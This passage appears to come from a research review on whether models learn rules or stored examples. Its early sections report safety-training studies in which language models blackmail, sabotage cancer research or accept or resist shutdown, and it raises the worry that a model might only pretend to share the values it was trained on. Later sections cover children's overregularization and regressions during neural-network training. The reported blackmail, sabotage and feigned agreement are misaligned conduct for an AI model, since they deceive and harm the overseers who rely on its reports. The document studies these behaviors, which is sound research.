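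Jin and colleagues also tried putting the codes in the prompt without any training. The detailed code made all three models they tested less helpful. They suggest that it draws attention to risky-sounding words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company. Both the detailed code and the cases made Llama-3-8B more vulnerable to the revised attack, which succeeded 44% of the time with no instructions, 72% with cases, and 78% with the detailed code.

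In the study, both the models trained with cases and those trained with the detailed code learned to reason before responding, so it does not compare examples with reasons, despite its title. The detailed code, which did worse, was a long list of prohibitions with little explanation, much like the rules-only spec of Li and colleagues. The advice dataset that worked so well at Anthropic is a set of cases with reasons. These findings are consistent with each other if a model needs both the purpose of a rule and some practice in applying it.

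The remaining disagreement is that subrules helped in Li and colleagues' study, while a detailed code hurt in Jin and colleagues' study. Li and colleagues used models four times as large and taught them the spec through millions of tokens of documents. Jin and colleagues trained a small model on 500 examples in which it had to find the relevant clause and apply it. The tests also differed, and subrules might help against a temptation the spec addresses, while a list of categories might do little against attacks designed to disguise a request's category.

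A developer could test this further by training four copies of one model on the same requests with the same decisions. The responses would include a reason for the first copy, a comparison with an earlier case for the second, both for the third, and neither for the fourth. Responses without reasons or comparisons would need neutral text to match the others in length. If reasons help because they identify the right features, they should help most on requests where the candidate rules give different answers, such as the question about medieval swords.

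### When training on principles fails to carry over

Google DeepMind researchers adapted both Anthropic methods to a larger model, Gemini 3 Flash. They fine-tuned it on single exchanges, mostly requests for difficult advice, and tested it in four unfamiliar settings, including long conversations with a simulated user who has delusions. Fine-tuning helped in all four settings. Training on documents helped in most of them, though the team spent many weeks without positive results.

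In one early attempt to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, each training example was reasonable, but the model began asking all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The examples showed only situations where asking was right, so they were all consistent with "always ask." Training on a principle can fail in the same way as training on refusals alone, and the remedy is also to cover cases where the behavior is wrong. The document that worked best explained when not to follow each trait.

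The effect of training on documents may also fade. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that choose the right action and why they avoid the alternative. A second copy was trained on documents about AIs that choose the wrong action, and a third on neither set. The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which had reported lower misalignment rates after training on the first kind. All three copies were then trained to reason about maths and code, without any safety training.

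On multiple-choice questions close to the training documents, the copies ranked as expected. On more realistic conversations, the copy trained on documents about good AIs mostly scored about the same as the copy trained on documents about bad AIs. On tasks that required the model to act, the three copies' average scores were indistinguishable. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents about bad AIs scored highest.

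So an account of good reasons alone may teach a model little about how to behave. These documents described other AIs, and no later training led the model to connect those AIs with itself. This fits what Li and colleagues found, that documents worked far better when fine-tuning on good behavior followed. Kutasov and colleagues reduced misalignment with 14 million tokens of stories about fictional AIs, but they then trained the model on general chat data, which may have helped it connect the characters with its own role.

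The two companies also differ on whether the effect lasts. Anthropic found that it survived reinforcement learning, but its researchers chose training tasks that reward harmless behavior, an easier test than training on maths and code. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found in *Alignment midtraining for animals* that the advantage of training on documents about values disappeared after instruction tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples.

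### Reciting the document

Training on reasons may transfer widely even if the model doesn't decide by the principles it was taught. The model may instead have memorized the constitution well enough to repeat the right passage for each situation.

Kutasov and colleagues compared models trained on different mixtures of documents. Models that recalled more facts about the constitution also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and blackmailed less often. The researchers infer from this strong correlation that the models had partly internalized the content. But the models were also trained on different amounts of this text, from few tokens to hundreds of millions, and more training could improve recall and behavior separately, without either causing the other.

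Other results show that a model's recall can improve without a matching improvement in its behavior. In the same work, reinforcement learning improved factual recall but not scores on the open-ended questions. At Google DeepMind, models could list the intended traits before they reliably showed them in conversation.

A better check would change the facts that a stated reason depends on. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model trained on advice accepts its own shutdown, explaining that it is "being decommissioned through a legitimate company process". Suppose the tester rewrites the emails so that the order comes from an intruder using a stolen password. A model that acts on its stated reason should question the order and alert the company, still without blackmailing anyone, whereas a model that has only learned to repeat the explanation might call the process legitimate again. The tester should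 first confirm that the model has noticed the stolen password, since otherwise the test would measure attention to detail.

A model could also understand the principles and only act as if it shared them. In an online discussion of *model spec midtraining*, one commenter worried that a model that already has a sense of its own identity might read the documents as a description of what its developers want to see, and pretend to agree. The researchers replied that they normally apply their method before the model is trained to be an assistant. For the blackmail tests, however, they used models that had already been trained as assistants. None of the tests described here would reliably detect this pretense if the model knew it was being tested.

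### Adopting a character

Training on reasons may also work by giving the model a better character to adopt, one of the four explanations of safe behavior set out at the start. Some of Anthropic's results favor this explanation. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and other misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Some of the stories showed AIs setting healthy boundaries or staying calm in difficult conversations. The stories did not target blackmail, and many described ordinary conversations with users, so a model could more easily learn a calm and decent character from them than a rule against blackmail. The researchers are unsure which feature of the stories matters, and any stories about kind AIs might work equally well.

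In a test where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude", though its misalignment rate was still quite high under its own name. Kutasov and colleagues think that another name detaches the model from the character shaped by safety training, so it falls back on expectations about AIs that it learned from fiction.

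They found a related gap in what models said about themselves. After training on the constitution, a model answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think". The gap remained after further training on good responses, and appeared even in Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers take it as a sign that the model had not fully taken on the Claude character. One would also expect this gap if the model had partly learned the constitution as facts about someone called Claude.

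In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 3 billion parameters from scratch, inserting short first-person reflections based on a constitution into about 10% of the pre-training documents. Fine-tuning then connected the voice in these reflections with the assistant. The benefits shrank when the fine-tuning responses did not match that voice. If the models had learned a general rule from the reflections, their behavior should have depended less on whose voice they were using.

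Models that saw reflections throughout pre-training made better choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in their training. A model that saw reflections only near the end did not improve on these dilemmas, but it resisted attempts to extract harmful answers at least as well as the others. If both improvements came from one rule about harm, they would probably have appeared together.

The character account may apply less well to future models. Anthropic's *persona selection model* raises the possibility that longer and more intensive post-training will make them less like characters, in which case stories and character descriptions might lose some of their effect.

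The effect of the name doesn't establish the character account either, because changing the name also makes a scenario less like the training examples. A tester could distinguish between these explanations by varying the name and the description of the AI independently. The table shows what each account predicts the model will do in a scenario that tempts it to sabotage research.

| AI in the scenario | General rule | Resemblance to examples | Adopted character |
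|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Good | Good | Good |
| Another name | Good | Worse | Worse |
| Another name, described as honest and careful | Good | Worse | Good |
| Claude, described as ruthless | Good | Mostly good | Worse |

The third row is the most useful, provided the description avoids wording from the training documents. Otherwise, the description would also make the scenario more similar to those documents, and a model that relies on resemblance might behave well because of that similarity.

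## Why children get worse before they get better

Many children learning English say "went" at first, then sometimes say "goed", and eventually go back to "went". "Goed" is an overregularization, a rule applied to an exception. Psychologists call this pattern U-shaped learning because accuracy plotted against age falls and then recovers. Parents almost never say "goed", so children must be extending a pattern they have heard in verbs such as "walked". Many psychologists took the error as proof that children had learned a rule. If they were right, a temporary drop in a language model's performance might mark the point where it stops relying on stored examples and starts using a rule.

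### How often children say "goed"

*Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), by Gary Marcus and colleagues, analyzed 11,521 past tenses of irregular verbs in the everyday speech of 83 children. It measured:

overregularization rate = overregularized forms ÷ (overregularized forms + correct irregular forms)

The median rate was only 2.5%. Textbooks often describe a stage in which "goed" replaces "went", but the researchers found no such stage. An earlier version of the study, by Marcus, Ullman and colleagues (1990), in *Overregularization*, gives figures for individual children. These are the four whose recordings it plots by age:

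| Child | Irregular past tenses | Overregularized (%) | Worst month (%) | Correct forms before the first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 2,823 | 2 | 6 | 424 |
| Sarah | 2,057 | 3 | 12 | 253 |
| Eve | 326 | 7 | 21 | 8 |
| Abe | 2,187 | 23 | 50 | Recordings began too late |

Abe's error rate was unusually high; only 3 of the 25 children with separate transcripts had rates above 8%. His errors also varied greatly by verb. He overregularized "say" 1% of the time, "go" 34% and "come" 74%. Children tended to make fewer errors on verbs whose past tense their parents used more often, but this explains only part of the variation. Abe's parents said "came" about as often as "found", yet he got "find" wrong only 2% of the time.

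In *More overregularizations after all* (2000), Maratsos objected that low averages can hide periods of frequent error. If a child got a common verb wrong half the time for three weeks and then always got it right, the error rate over three years would be about 1%. Recordings made two or three times a month, like Adam's, would probably catch only one or two days of those three weeks. Common verbs also dominate the total. Abe used "say" in the past tense 280 times, with three errors. He used 40 verbs fewer than ten times each, for a total of only 152 past tenses, and overregularized 59% of them. According to *The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity* (Belth, Payne and colleagues, 2021), later studies put the overall rate at 8–10%.

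The way researchers ask also affects how often children overregularize. In one experiment that Marcus and colleagues describe, children heard a verb in another tense and had to supply the past tense. They overregularized 29% of the time at ages 3–4, 49% at ages 5–6 and 1% at ages 7–8. Hearing "swing" just before answering probably makes "swinged" more likely. Abe's conversations support this, since an adult had recently used the basic form of the verb before 10.4% of his overregularizations but only 4.4% of his correct uses of the same verbs.

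### Whether performance really falls

A child with a low but constant error rate could easily start with a run of correct forms by chance. If the error rate is p, the probability of n correct forms in a row is:

P(n correct in a row) = (1 − p)ⁿ

This gives about 0.0006 for Adam's 424 correct forms and about 0.0004 for Sarah's 253, so both children almost certainly got worse. It gives 0.54 for Eve's eight, so we can't tell whether she did. Of the 23 verbs Adam overregularized, he had earlier used 15 correctly, so his errors were not limited to verbs he had just learned.

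So some children do get worse, though not by much. The correct forms never disappear, and a child may say "came" and "comed" in the same conversation. Errors also persist for a long time. Adam overregularized "feel" shortly before his third birthday and again after his fifth.

### A rule that fills gaps in memory

One explanation is that children memorize irregular past tenses and use a rule for everything else. In *Words and Rules*, Pinker proposes that a remembered form blocks the rule, so an adult who remembers "broke" does not say "breaked". A child's memory is less reliable, so the child sometimes fails to recall "broke" and adds "-ed" instead. Adults do the same with rare verbs. Most would give "shended" as the past tense of "shend", an old verb meaning "to shame", although the correct form is "shent".

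This account combines a rule with stored examples. The rule applies to any verb, however unusual it sounds, so people readily say "ploamphed" as the past tense of the invented verb "ploamph". Irregular verbs are more like the stored examples in the similarity model. College students asked for the past tense of the invented verb "spling" mostly gave "splang" or "splung", which resemble "sang" and "stung".

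The account also predicts that overregularization should start when children learn the rule. Before then, a failure of memory should leave the verb unchanged, as in "yesterday I come". *Why do children say “breaked”?* (Marcus, 1996) found that overregularization began at about the time children started to mark the past tense of regular verbs reliably. Adam marked it in 8% of the places that required it before his first overregularization and in 73% afterwards. For Sarah the figures were 44% and 85%. Errors should then fade gradually as memory improves with practice. The rate fell from 4.2% in preschoolers to 2.5% in first graders and 1% in fourth graders, and was about one in 25,000 in adults.

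If this explanation is right, the dip depends partly on how researchers count errors. For example, a child might remember "came" 90% of the time and, before learning the rule, say "come" the other 10%. The overregularization rate leaves out unchanged verbs, so the child appears to make no errors. After learning the rule, the child says "comed" instead of "come", and the rate rises to 10%. The child's memory for "came" has not changed, and if "yesterday I come" had counted as an error, accuracy would have stayed at 90%, with no dip. Marcus and colleagues had a good reason to exclude unchanged verbs, since they wanted to know how children mark the past tense once they try to.

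### One network for every verb

In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland showed that a learner without an explicit rule could also overregularize. They built a simple neural network with one set of units for the sounds of a verb and another for the sounds of its past tense. Training adjusted the connections between the two sets. The network had no list of words and did not treat regular and irregular verbs differently. Because similar verbs shared connections, learning that "cling" becomes "clung" also affected how the network handled "sting". The network learned its first irregular verbs correctly, then overregularized them, then recovered.

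Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected in 1988 that the dip came from a sudden change in the training data. As Marcus and colleagues explain, Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular. After ten rounds, they added 410 more verbs, which made 80% of the set regular. The many regular verbs strengthened the connections to "-ed", which temporarily overwhelmed the connections needed for irregular ones.

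Pinker and Prince found no such change in children's experience. In vocabulary samples from Adam, Eve and Sarah, the share of regular verbs stayed at around half before, during and after the start of overregularization. The spurt in children's vocabulary growth usually comes at about 18 months, more than a year too early to explain overregularization. Marcus later found that the share of regular verbs in children's vocabularies rose more slowly during overregularization than before it, the opposite of what the early network needed.

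A network that learns from similarity should also make more errors on irregular verbs that resemble regular ones. "Feel", for example, should become "feeled" partly because of "healed" and "peeled". Marcus found no such effect, although children did seem to make fewer errors on irregular verbs that resembled other irregular verbs. But the contrast was small. In the 1990 analysis, the average correlation between errors and the strength of similar irregular verbs was −0.08, while the correlations for similar regular verbs were 0.04 and 0.05, depending on the measure. Only the correlation for irregular verbs differed reliably from zero. The analysis could easily have missed a weak effect of similar regular verbs.

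Comparisons between languages provide better evidence for a rule that doesn't depend on how common a pattern is. German has several plural endings, and fewer than 10% of nouns take "-s". Yet German speakers add "-s" to names and borrowed words, and children often overapply it. A network that favors the most common pattern would have trouble reproducing this behavior. But Marcus and colleagues acknowledged that someone might design a single network that behaves as children do. They argued that the design that produces both kinds of behavior would then be the explanation, not merely the use of a network.

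### Many small dips

Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman questioned whether there was one large dip to explain. They observed that children alternate between correct and overregularized forms of individual irregular verbs, at times and rates that differ from verb to verb. Kirov and Cotterell call this pattern a "micro" U-shape in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018).

A learner's accuracy can dip slightly even when the learner isn't changing. If a child has a constant 90% chance of getting a verb right, there is about a 61% chance that, in ten uses, an error will come after a correct form. Marcus and colleagues raised this problem with Plunkett and Marchman's early work, comparing such sequences to coin tosses. To show a real decline for one verb, researchers need enough uses of that verb to compare its error rates over time.

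Kirov and Cotterell revisited the question with a more modern network, an encoder-decoder, which reads a verb one sound at a time and then produces its past tense the same way. They trained it on about 80% of a set of 4,039 verbs, of which 168 were irregular. Every verb counted equally, and the training data stayed the same through all 100 passes, which avoided Pinker and Prince's objection.

The network learned nearly all the training verbs, including 97.6% of the irregular ones. It was about 99% correct on regular verbs it had not seen. Pinker and Prince had estimated that the 1986 network preferred the correct form for only about 67% of verbs. The newer network also made more childlike errors, mostly forms such as "throwed" for irregular verbs it had not seen.

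There was no clear overall dip, but some irregular verbs went back and forth. For "cling", the network produced "clinged" at pass 5, "clung" at 11, "clinged" at 14, "clung" at 18 and "clinged" at 21 before settling on "clung". A change in the training data can't explain these reversals. Neither can a rule that blocks or fails to block a stored word, unless the network developed something like that during training, which Kirov and Cotterell did not test. Belth and colleagues note that later researchers found this type of network matched people's choices for invented words less well than the first results suggested.

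Accuracy can also dip in a learner that stores explicit rules. Belth and colleagues built one that memorizes verbs until it finds a rule with few enough exceptions. They trained it on vocabularies of increasing size, beginning with the most common verbs. Its accuracy on irregular verbs it had trained on fell twice, each time as its accuracy on new verbs rose most sharply. The traditional account predicts this dip. But common English verbs are disproportionately irregular, so the share of irregular verbs probably fell here too as the vocabulary grew, though less abruptly than in Rumelhart and McClelland's experiment.

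### Blocks that would not balance

Children can also get worse at tasks that don't involve language. In the 1970s, Annette Karmiloff-Smith and Bärbel Inhelder asked children to balance blocks on a narrow bar. Some blocks balanced at the middle, but others had a weight, sometimes hidden, at one end.

Children of four or five often succeeded by moving each block around until they felt it balance. Children of about six or seven placed every block at its middle. When a weighted block fell, they tried the middle again, and some decided that the block could not balance. Older children took the weight into account and succeeded again.

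The middle group had a theory that things balance in the middle, and it made them worse at a task that younger children managed without one. Their errors had a different source from "goed", which on Pinker's account children say because memory has failed and they fall back on a rule. The children with the blocks could presumably still have balanced them by feel, but because of their theory they didn't try.

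The theory was still an advance in that it let a child predict where a new block would balance before touching it, and it worked for every evenly weighted block. A test score can therefore fall while a child's thinking becomes more general, as happens when a child moves from Rule II to Rule III on the balance scale. The more general rule can also be wrong, as it was with the blocks. Similarly, a learner that acquires the rule "refuse if a weapon is mentioned" might get worse at answering questions about kitchen knives.

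### From rules to remembered examples

Learners can also move from rules to examples. In *Are There Representational Shifts During Category Learning?* (2002), Mark Johansen and Thomas Palmeri taught adults to sort objects into two categories and tested them on new objects at several points during training. Early on, many people sorted the new objects by a single feature. With more practice, their answers increasingly matched those of a model that compares each object with remembered examples.

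The task encouraged this change. No simple rule based on a single feature sorted all the training objects correctly, and the same few objects appeared repeatedly, which made them easy to remember. A large and varied set of objects with a perfectly reliable rule might have produced a different result.

Still, the experiment shows that the order can reverse. A language model that extends a simple rule to new requests early in training may stop doing so after it has seen the same examples many times. A researcher who tests only the finished model could miss the change. The partial-exposure test would be more informative if run on several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training.

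### How many exceptions a rule can survive

The linguist Charles Yang has proposed an exact condition for when a learner will adopt a rule. Yang (2016), in *The Price of Linguistic Productivity*, calls it the Tolerance Principle. If a rule could apply to N different items and e of them are exceptions, the learner adopts the rule only if:

e ≤ N ÷ ln N

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The idea is that learners choose whichever method is faster. Someone with a rule must check a word against the list of exceptions before applying the rule, so a regular word takes e checks. The alternative is to memorize all N words and search through them, starting with the most common. If a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of ordinary language, this search takes about N ÷ ln N checks on average. With more exceptions than that, memorizing everything is faster.

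With 16 items, the limit is 16 ÷ 2.77, or 5.77, so a rule can have five exceptions but not six. With 1,000 items, the limit is 1,000 ÷ 6.91, or about 145. That is a fall from 36% of the items to 14%, so a rule can have a larger share of exceptions when the vocabulary is small.

English verbs as a whole easily meet the condition. In one collection of speech to children that Belth and colleagues used, 120 of 1,494 past-tense verbs were irregular, well below the limit of about 204. But if half of the verbs young children know are irregular, as Pinker and Prince's samples suggest, the principle rules out "-ed" for any vocabulary of more than seven verbs. Children do learn the rule, so either the principle is wrong or the samples missed many regular verbs. The samples could plausibly have missed them because regular verbs tend to be rare, and Geoffrey Sampson had already criticized the samples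 for this reason. If he was right, the mix of verbs in a child's vocabulary might matter more to the start of overregularization than Pinker and Prince thought.

Rushen Shi and Emeryse Emond tested the limit on 14-month-old infants in 2023. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (Friedman, Harnad and Shi, 2026) describes the experiment. Infants heard 16 sentences, most of which followed a rule about changing word order. They extended the rule to new sentences when there were 5 exceptions but not when there were 6. They did about equally well when 11 of the 16 sentences, 80% or 100% followed the rule, and about equally poorly when 10 of the 16 or 50% did. This suggests that performance drops suddenly rather than gradually.

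The change happens where Yang's formula predicts, but other formulas would fit too. A learner that accepts a rule when no more than a third of the items are exceptions would also accept it with 5 exceptions out of 16 and reject it with 6. A larger set would distinguish the two. With 100 items, Yang's limit is about 21 exceptions, while the one-third limit is 33.

### The same test on a small language model

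Friedman and colleagues tested whether language models have the same limit. They used BabyBERTa, a small model designed to learn from about as much language as a child hears, and trained many copies from scratch on sentences made of random invented words. A sentence that followed the rule had three words in the order ABC and then the same words in the order BAC, while an exception had ACB as its second half. The researchers varied the number of sentences and the share of exceptions, and trained each model for either 4 or 10 passes through the data.

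They then gave the models pairs of sentences made of new words. One sentence followed the rule and the other ended in CAB, an order absent from training. A model passed if it assigned the rule-following sentence a higher probability.

In the six conditions where the models learned something and the researchers looked for a jump, accuracy declined gradually as exceptions increased and did not change significantly at Yang's limit. Models often did well with more exceptions than the principle allows. A second experiment used strings of 16 zeros and ones, with the rule that a string should start with 1. Accuracy again declined gradually, with no significant drop at the limit.

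Repetition also affected learning, contrary to the principle, which counts only how many different items there are, not how often each occurs. With 4,000 sentences, models learned nothing after 4 passes but a substantial amount after 10. The results after 10 passes were similar to those from 4 passes over 10,000 sentences, which is also 40,000 presentations in total. The infants in related experiments learned from fewer than ten examples, each repeated only a few times.

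The results are good evidence that BabyBERTa does not learn as the principle says infants do. But the test may be too lenient to show whether a model has adopted a rule. A model that learned only that 70% of strings start with 1 and 30% with 0 would still prefer the string with 1 in every pair and score 100%, without treating the strings with 0 as exceptions. Having the model complete new strings would distinguish the two possibilities, because a model that had adopted the rule should nearly always start a new string with 1, while one that had learned the proportions should do so about 70% of the time. Larger models might also behave differently, since BabyBERTa has only eight layers and these copies had no other training.

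### What a dip says about the learner

A real dip in performance shows that new learning has interfered with or replaced something the learner could do before, but not that the new learning is a rule. Rumelhart and McClelland's network dipped without having explicit rules, while the learner built by Belth and colleagues dipped because it had them. Before drawing any conclusion, a researcher should check that the training data, test and scoring stayed the same.

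The kind of error children make is more informative than the fall in their accuracy. "Goed" follows the regular pattern, whereas a child who had forgotten "went" might hesitate or say "go". A learner that relies on similarity could also produce "goed", so a better test for a rule is a word unlike any the learner knows, such as "ploamph". People add "-ed" to such words too, but the 1986 network produced no output for some regular verbs unlike those in its training, including "jump" and "pump".

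A learner can also acquire a rule without getting worse first. A child with a perfect memory for irregular verbs would keep saying "went" after learning to add "-ed", and the change would show only when the child used new verbs. Steady performance on familiar items is therefore no evidence that the learner still depends on examples.

Recovery is just as ambiguous, because a learner can memorize the exceptions or find a better rule. Testing the learner on new exceptions can show which one happened. An adult who has stopped saying "goed" still says "shended" instead of "shent", because they memorized particular verbs. A child who has learned how weight affects balance can balance a lopsided block the first day they see it.

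## Temporary regressions in neural networks

Recordings of children capture only a small part of what they hear and say. With a neural network, a researcher can keep the training data fixed, save checkpoints throughout training and test each one as often as necessary. The researcher can then check whether a temporary drop in accuracy like the one in children's past tenses can occur without any change in the data, and whether the errors follow a rule.

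### A curve with one raised section

Irregular verbs are a messy test case because they differ in how common they are and in how much they resemble regular verbs. *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (Sabatelli, 2026) used a curve instead. The network received a number x between 0 and 1 and had to give the curve's height at x. The correct answer was sin(2πx) over most of the range, but 0.8 higher between 0.55 and 0.70. The sine curve corresponds to the "-ed" rule, and the points in the raised section are the exceptions.

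The network had two hidden layers of 128 units and made 1,200 passes through 256 examples, about 15% of them exceptions. Sabatelli ran the experiment 20 times with different random starting points. To see where the predictions for exceptions lay between the regular and the correct answers, Sabatelli measured their offset:

offset = average of (prediction − regular answer)

The average covers the middle of the raised section. An offset of 0 means the network gives the regular answer, and an offset of 0.8 means it gives the correct one. At x = 0.625, for example, the regular answer is −0.71 and the correct answer is 0.09. A prediction of −0.28 is a little over halfway between them, with an offset of 0.43.

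Early in training the offset reached about 0.65, then fell to 0.43 before rising again toward 0.8. As it fell, the error on exceptions grew several-fold while the error on regular points kept shrinking.

The offset shows which side of the correct answer a prediction falls on, which the error on exceptions would not have shown. For example, predictions of −0.28 and 0.46 are equally far from the correct answer of 0.09, but only −0.28 is on the same side as the sine curve.

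Sabatelli then varied the share of exceptions from 2.5% to 40%, keeping the total number of examples the same. The dip, measured from peak to lowest point, was about 0.5 with 2.5% exceptions and almost zero with 40%. At 2.5%, the offset had peaked somewhere above 0.5, so the dip took the predictions most of the way back to the sine curve.

A simple calculation suggests why rare exceptions suffer more. If the network gave the regular answer to every exception, its average squared error would rise by:

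added error = share of exceptions × 0.8²

This is 0.016 with 2.5% exceptions and 0.256 with 40%, so the potential gain from correcting the exceptions during training is 16 times as large at 40%.

### Whether the network had learned the exceptions

Sabatelli concludes that the network partly learned the exceptions and then regressed. The regression toward the sine curve is clear, but the early success may have a simpler explanation. Such networks usually start with outputs close to zero. In the middle of the raised section, the sine curve averages about −0.70, so the correct answers average about 0.10. A network that outputs zero everywhere would have an offset of 0.70 before it learned anything. A straight line fitted to all the training data would have an offset of about 0.60. The observed peak offset of 0.65 lies between these values, so the network may just have produced a nearly flat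 line that happened to pass close to the exceptions.

The error on exceptions fell at first by a factor of 1.5 to 2. This does not necessarily show that the network was learning them, because only moving its output from zero to the average of the training data, 0.12, would cut that error by a factor of about 1.4.

Sabatelli's results for three other regular curves also fit this explanation. The raised section stayed in the same place and was again 0.8 higher than the regular curve. Two of the curves produced a dip, and in one the offset fell from 0.768 to 0.412. The third produced almost no dip (a depth of 0.005), and Sabatelli does not settle why. In the middle of the raised section, the two curves with a dip average about −0.9 and −0.7, so zero is again close to the correct answers. The curve without a dip averages about 0.5 there, and the correct answers average about 1.3. A network that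 starts near zero has to pass the regular answer to reach the correct one, so it does not start out nearly correct and then get worse.

Two further experiments could test whether the early success comes from learning the exceptions. The first is to train the same network on the sine curve alone. If its offset were also high at first, the exceptions would not explain the early success. The second is to lower the section by 0.8 instead of raising it. A dip should still appear if the network learns exceptions early, but not if the early success comes from starting near zero.

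### Grammar scores that fall and recover

Like Friedman and colleagues, researchers often test a language model's grammar by checking to which sentence in a closely matched pair the model assigns a higher probability. *ZhoBLiMP* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested 705 checkpoints, from models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 118 types of Chinese sentence pair covering 15 areas of grammar. In at least four areas, accuracy dipped early in training and then recovered.

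Liu and colleagues examined one type of pair in detail. The grammatical sentence is a question about what "that man" will do, and the ungrammatical one has "any man" instead. During the first million tokens of training, the model came to favor "any", which lowered its accuracy. Between 10 million and 100 million tokens, it switched to the correct phrase. At around 100 million tokens, it also began to assign a higher probability to the rest of the sentence when it followed the correct phrase. They speculate that models learn patterns within phrases first and connections across a whole sentence later, which would explain the dip without assuming that the model had learned a grammatical rule. An untrained model also chooses more or less at random, so accuracy on these pairs probably fell from about 50%, in which case the model had no correct behavior to lose.

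Some apparent regressions in English come from a simple bias. In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained 48 copies of GPT-2 from scratch. Accuracy fell and then rose on sentences that needed a singular verb, but rose sharply and then fell on those that needed a plural verb. Early in training, the models favored plural verbs whatever the subject, which lowered accuracy on the singular sentences and raised it on the plural ones. A researcher who looked only at the singular sentences would have seen a U-shaped curve and might have inferred that the models had lost some knowledge of grammar.

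In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) found a sequence that looks more like how children learn past tenses. They used ten training runs for each of several models with up to 410 million parameters. The models had to choose the right verb after phrases such as "the athlete near the bikes", where the noun closest to the verb is not its subject. The table shows an idealized version of the pattern for "is" and "are".

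| Start of sentence | Correct verb | Early in training | Next | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The athlete near the bike | is | Right | Right | Right |
| The athlete near the bikes | is | Right | Wrong | Right |
| The athletes near the bikes | are | Wrong | Right | Right |
| The athletes near the bike | are | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

At first the models nearly always favored "is", the more frequent word. They then began to match the verb to the nearest noun, and only later to the subject. In the idealized pattern, average accuracy is 50% in each of the first two periods, because the models start getting one kind of sentence right and another kind wrong. The real averages also improved little during the first few hundred training steps.

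The models get the verb after "The athlete near the bikes" right, then wrong, then right again, just as children say "went", then "goed", then "went" again. The models' errors also follow a rule, which is to match the verb to the nearest noun. But the models got this sentence right at first only because they favored "is" everywhere. With other verbs, whose plural form is more common, they favored the plural first, and the dip in accuracy appeared in sentences with plural subjects. This reversal is good evidence that the early success came from word frequency. Michaelov and Arnett describe their analysis as exploratory, so the exact sequence needs confirmation.

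Word frequency and other simple cues can produce high scores on many grammar tests. In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) tested a model that uses only word frequency. It got every sentence pair right in 7 of 67 types of grammar test. On some types, neural models did well at first and then got worse. For one of these, always choosing words like "she" over words like "herself" gives a perfect score. A model that stops doing this may be learning more about grammar, even as its score falls.

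Studies that report no dip have often used methods that could miss one. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) followed models as they learned word forms, such as "books" rather than "book" after "I love". The average preference for correct forms rose and then leveled off, but an average over many tests can hide a dip in a few of them. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (Manna, Snyder and Tabor, 2026) found that none of 67 types of sentence pair went from right early in training to wrong at the end, while 24 were wrong both times. The study compared only the first 30% of checkpoints with the last 30%, so it would have missed a dip in between.

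A decline can also be lasting. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) reports one grammar test on which a small model improved early and then gradually got worse, ending well below chance.

### General solutions that arrive late or disappear

A network can also memorize its training data first and generalize much later, which is called grokking. For example, a network trained on half of the sums in a modular addition table soon answers those sums correctly but gets most of the others wrong. With enough further training, it may begin to answer the others correctly too. There is no regression, because accuracy on the training sums stays high throughout, and accuracy on the other sums stays low and then rises.

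One common explanation is that training often includes a small penalty for large weights:

total loss = error on the training data + λ × sum of squared weights

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. Once the network has memorized the data, the error is close to zero and the penalty matters more. If λ is 0.001 and the squared weights add up to 400 for the memorized solution and 100 for the general one, the penalties are 0.4 and 0.1. Training therefore favors the general solution, but the network may take a long time to reach it and doesn't always do so, as Hu and colleagues found when they kept training on addition.

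A model can also learn a general solution first and then replace it with memorization, which is called transient generalization. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied this in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, using small transformers that predicted the next symbol in a sequence. They fixed a set of Markov chains before training and generated all the training sequences from them. A Markov chain is a table that gives the probability of each possible next symbol, given the current one.

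A model can solve this task in two ways. It can count which symbols have followed the current one so far in the sequence, which works for any chain. Or it can identify which training chain produced the sequence and use a stored copy of that chain's table. The second method needs fewer symbols, so it predicts the training sequences better, but it fails on new chains.

The outcome depended on the number of chains:

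| Number of training chains | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | It memorized the chains and never learned to count pairs of symbols |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It learned the general method, then switched to memorization |
| More than about 7,000 | It kept the general method |

The lower limit seems to depend on which solution develops faster. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the general method, the limit roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by telling the model which chain it was seeing, the limit rose about tenfold. The upper limit probably reflects how many tables the network can store and retrieve. They estimated it from how long the general method lasted:

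duration ∝ 1 ÷ (7,000 − number of chains)²

By this estimate, the general method lasts about four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000. Someone who stops training during that time would conclude that the model generalizes, but with more training the same model would fail on new chains.

The researchers also confirmed the switch inside the network. While a model that had memorized its chains was reading a sequence from one chain, they inserted the model's internal summary of a sequence from another. The model then predicted according to the chain the summary came from. A model that only counted symbols in the sequence it was reading would not be expected to do this.

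Transient generalization resembles the first half of a U-shaped learning curve, in that accuracy on some items rises and then falls, but different items get worse. A child who starts to say "goed" gets worse at a familiar exception but better at new regular verbs. In transient generalization, performance keeps improving on familiar chains and declines on new ones. A researcher who sees a score fall can tell the two apart by testing familiar exceptions and new regular items separately.

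### Four marks of a rule-driven regression

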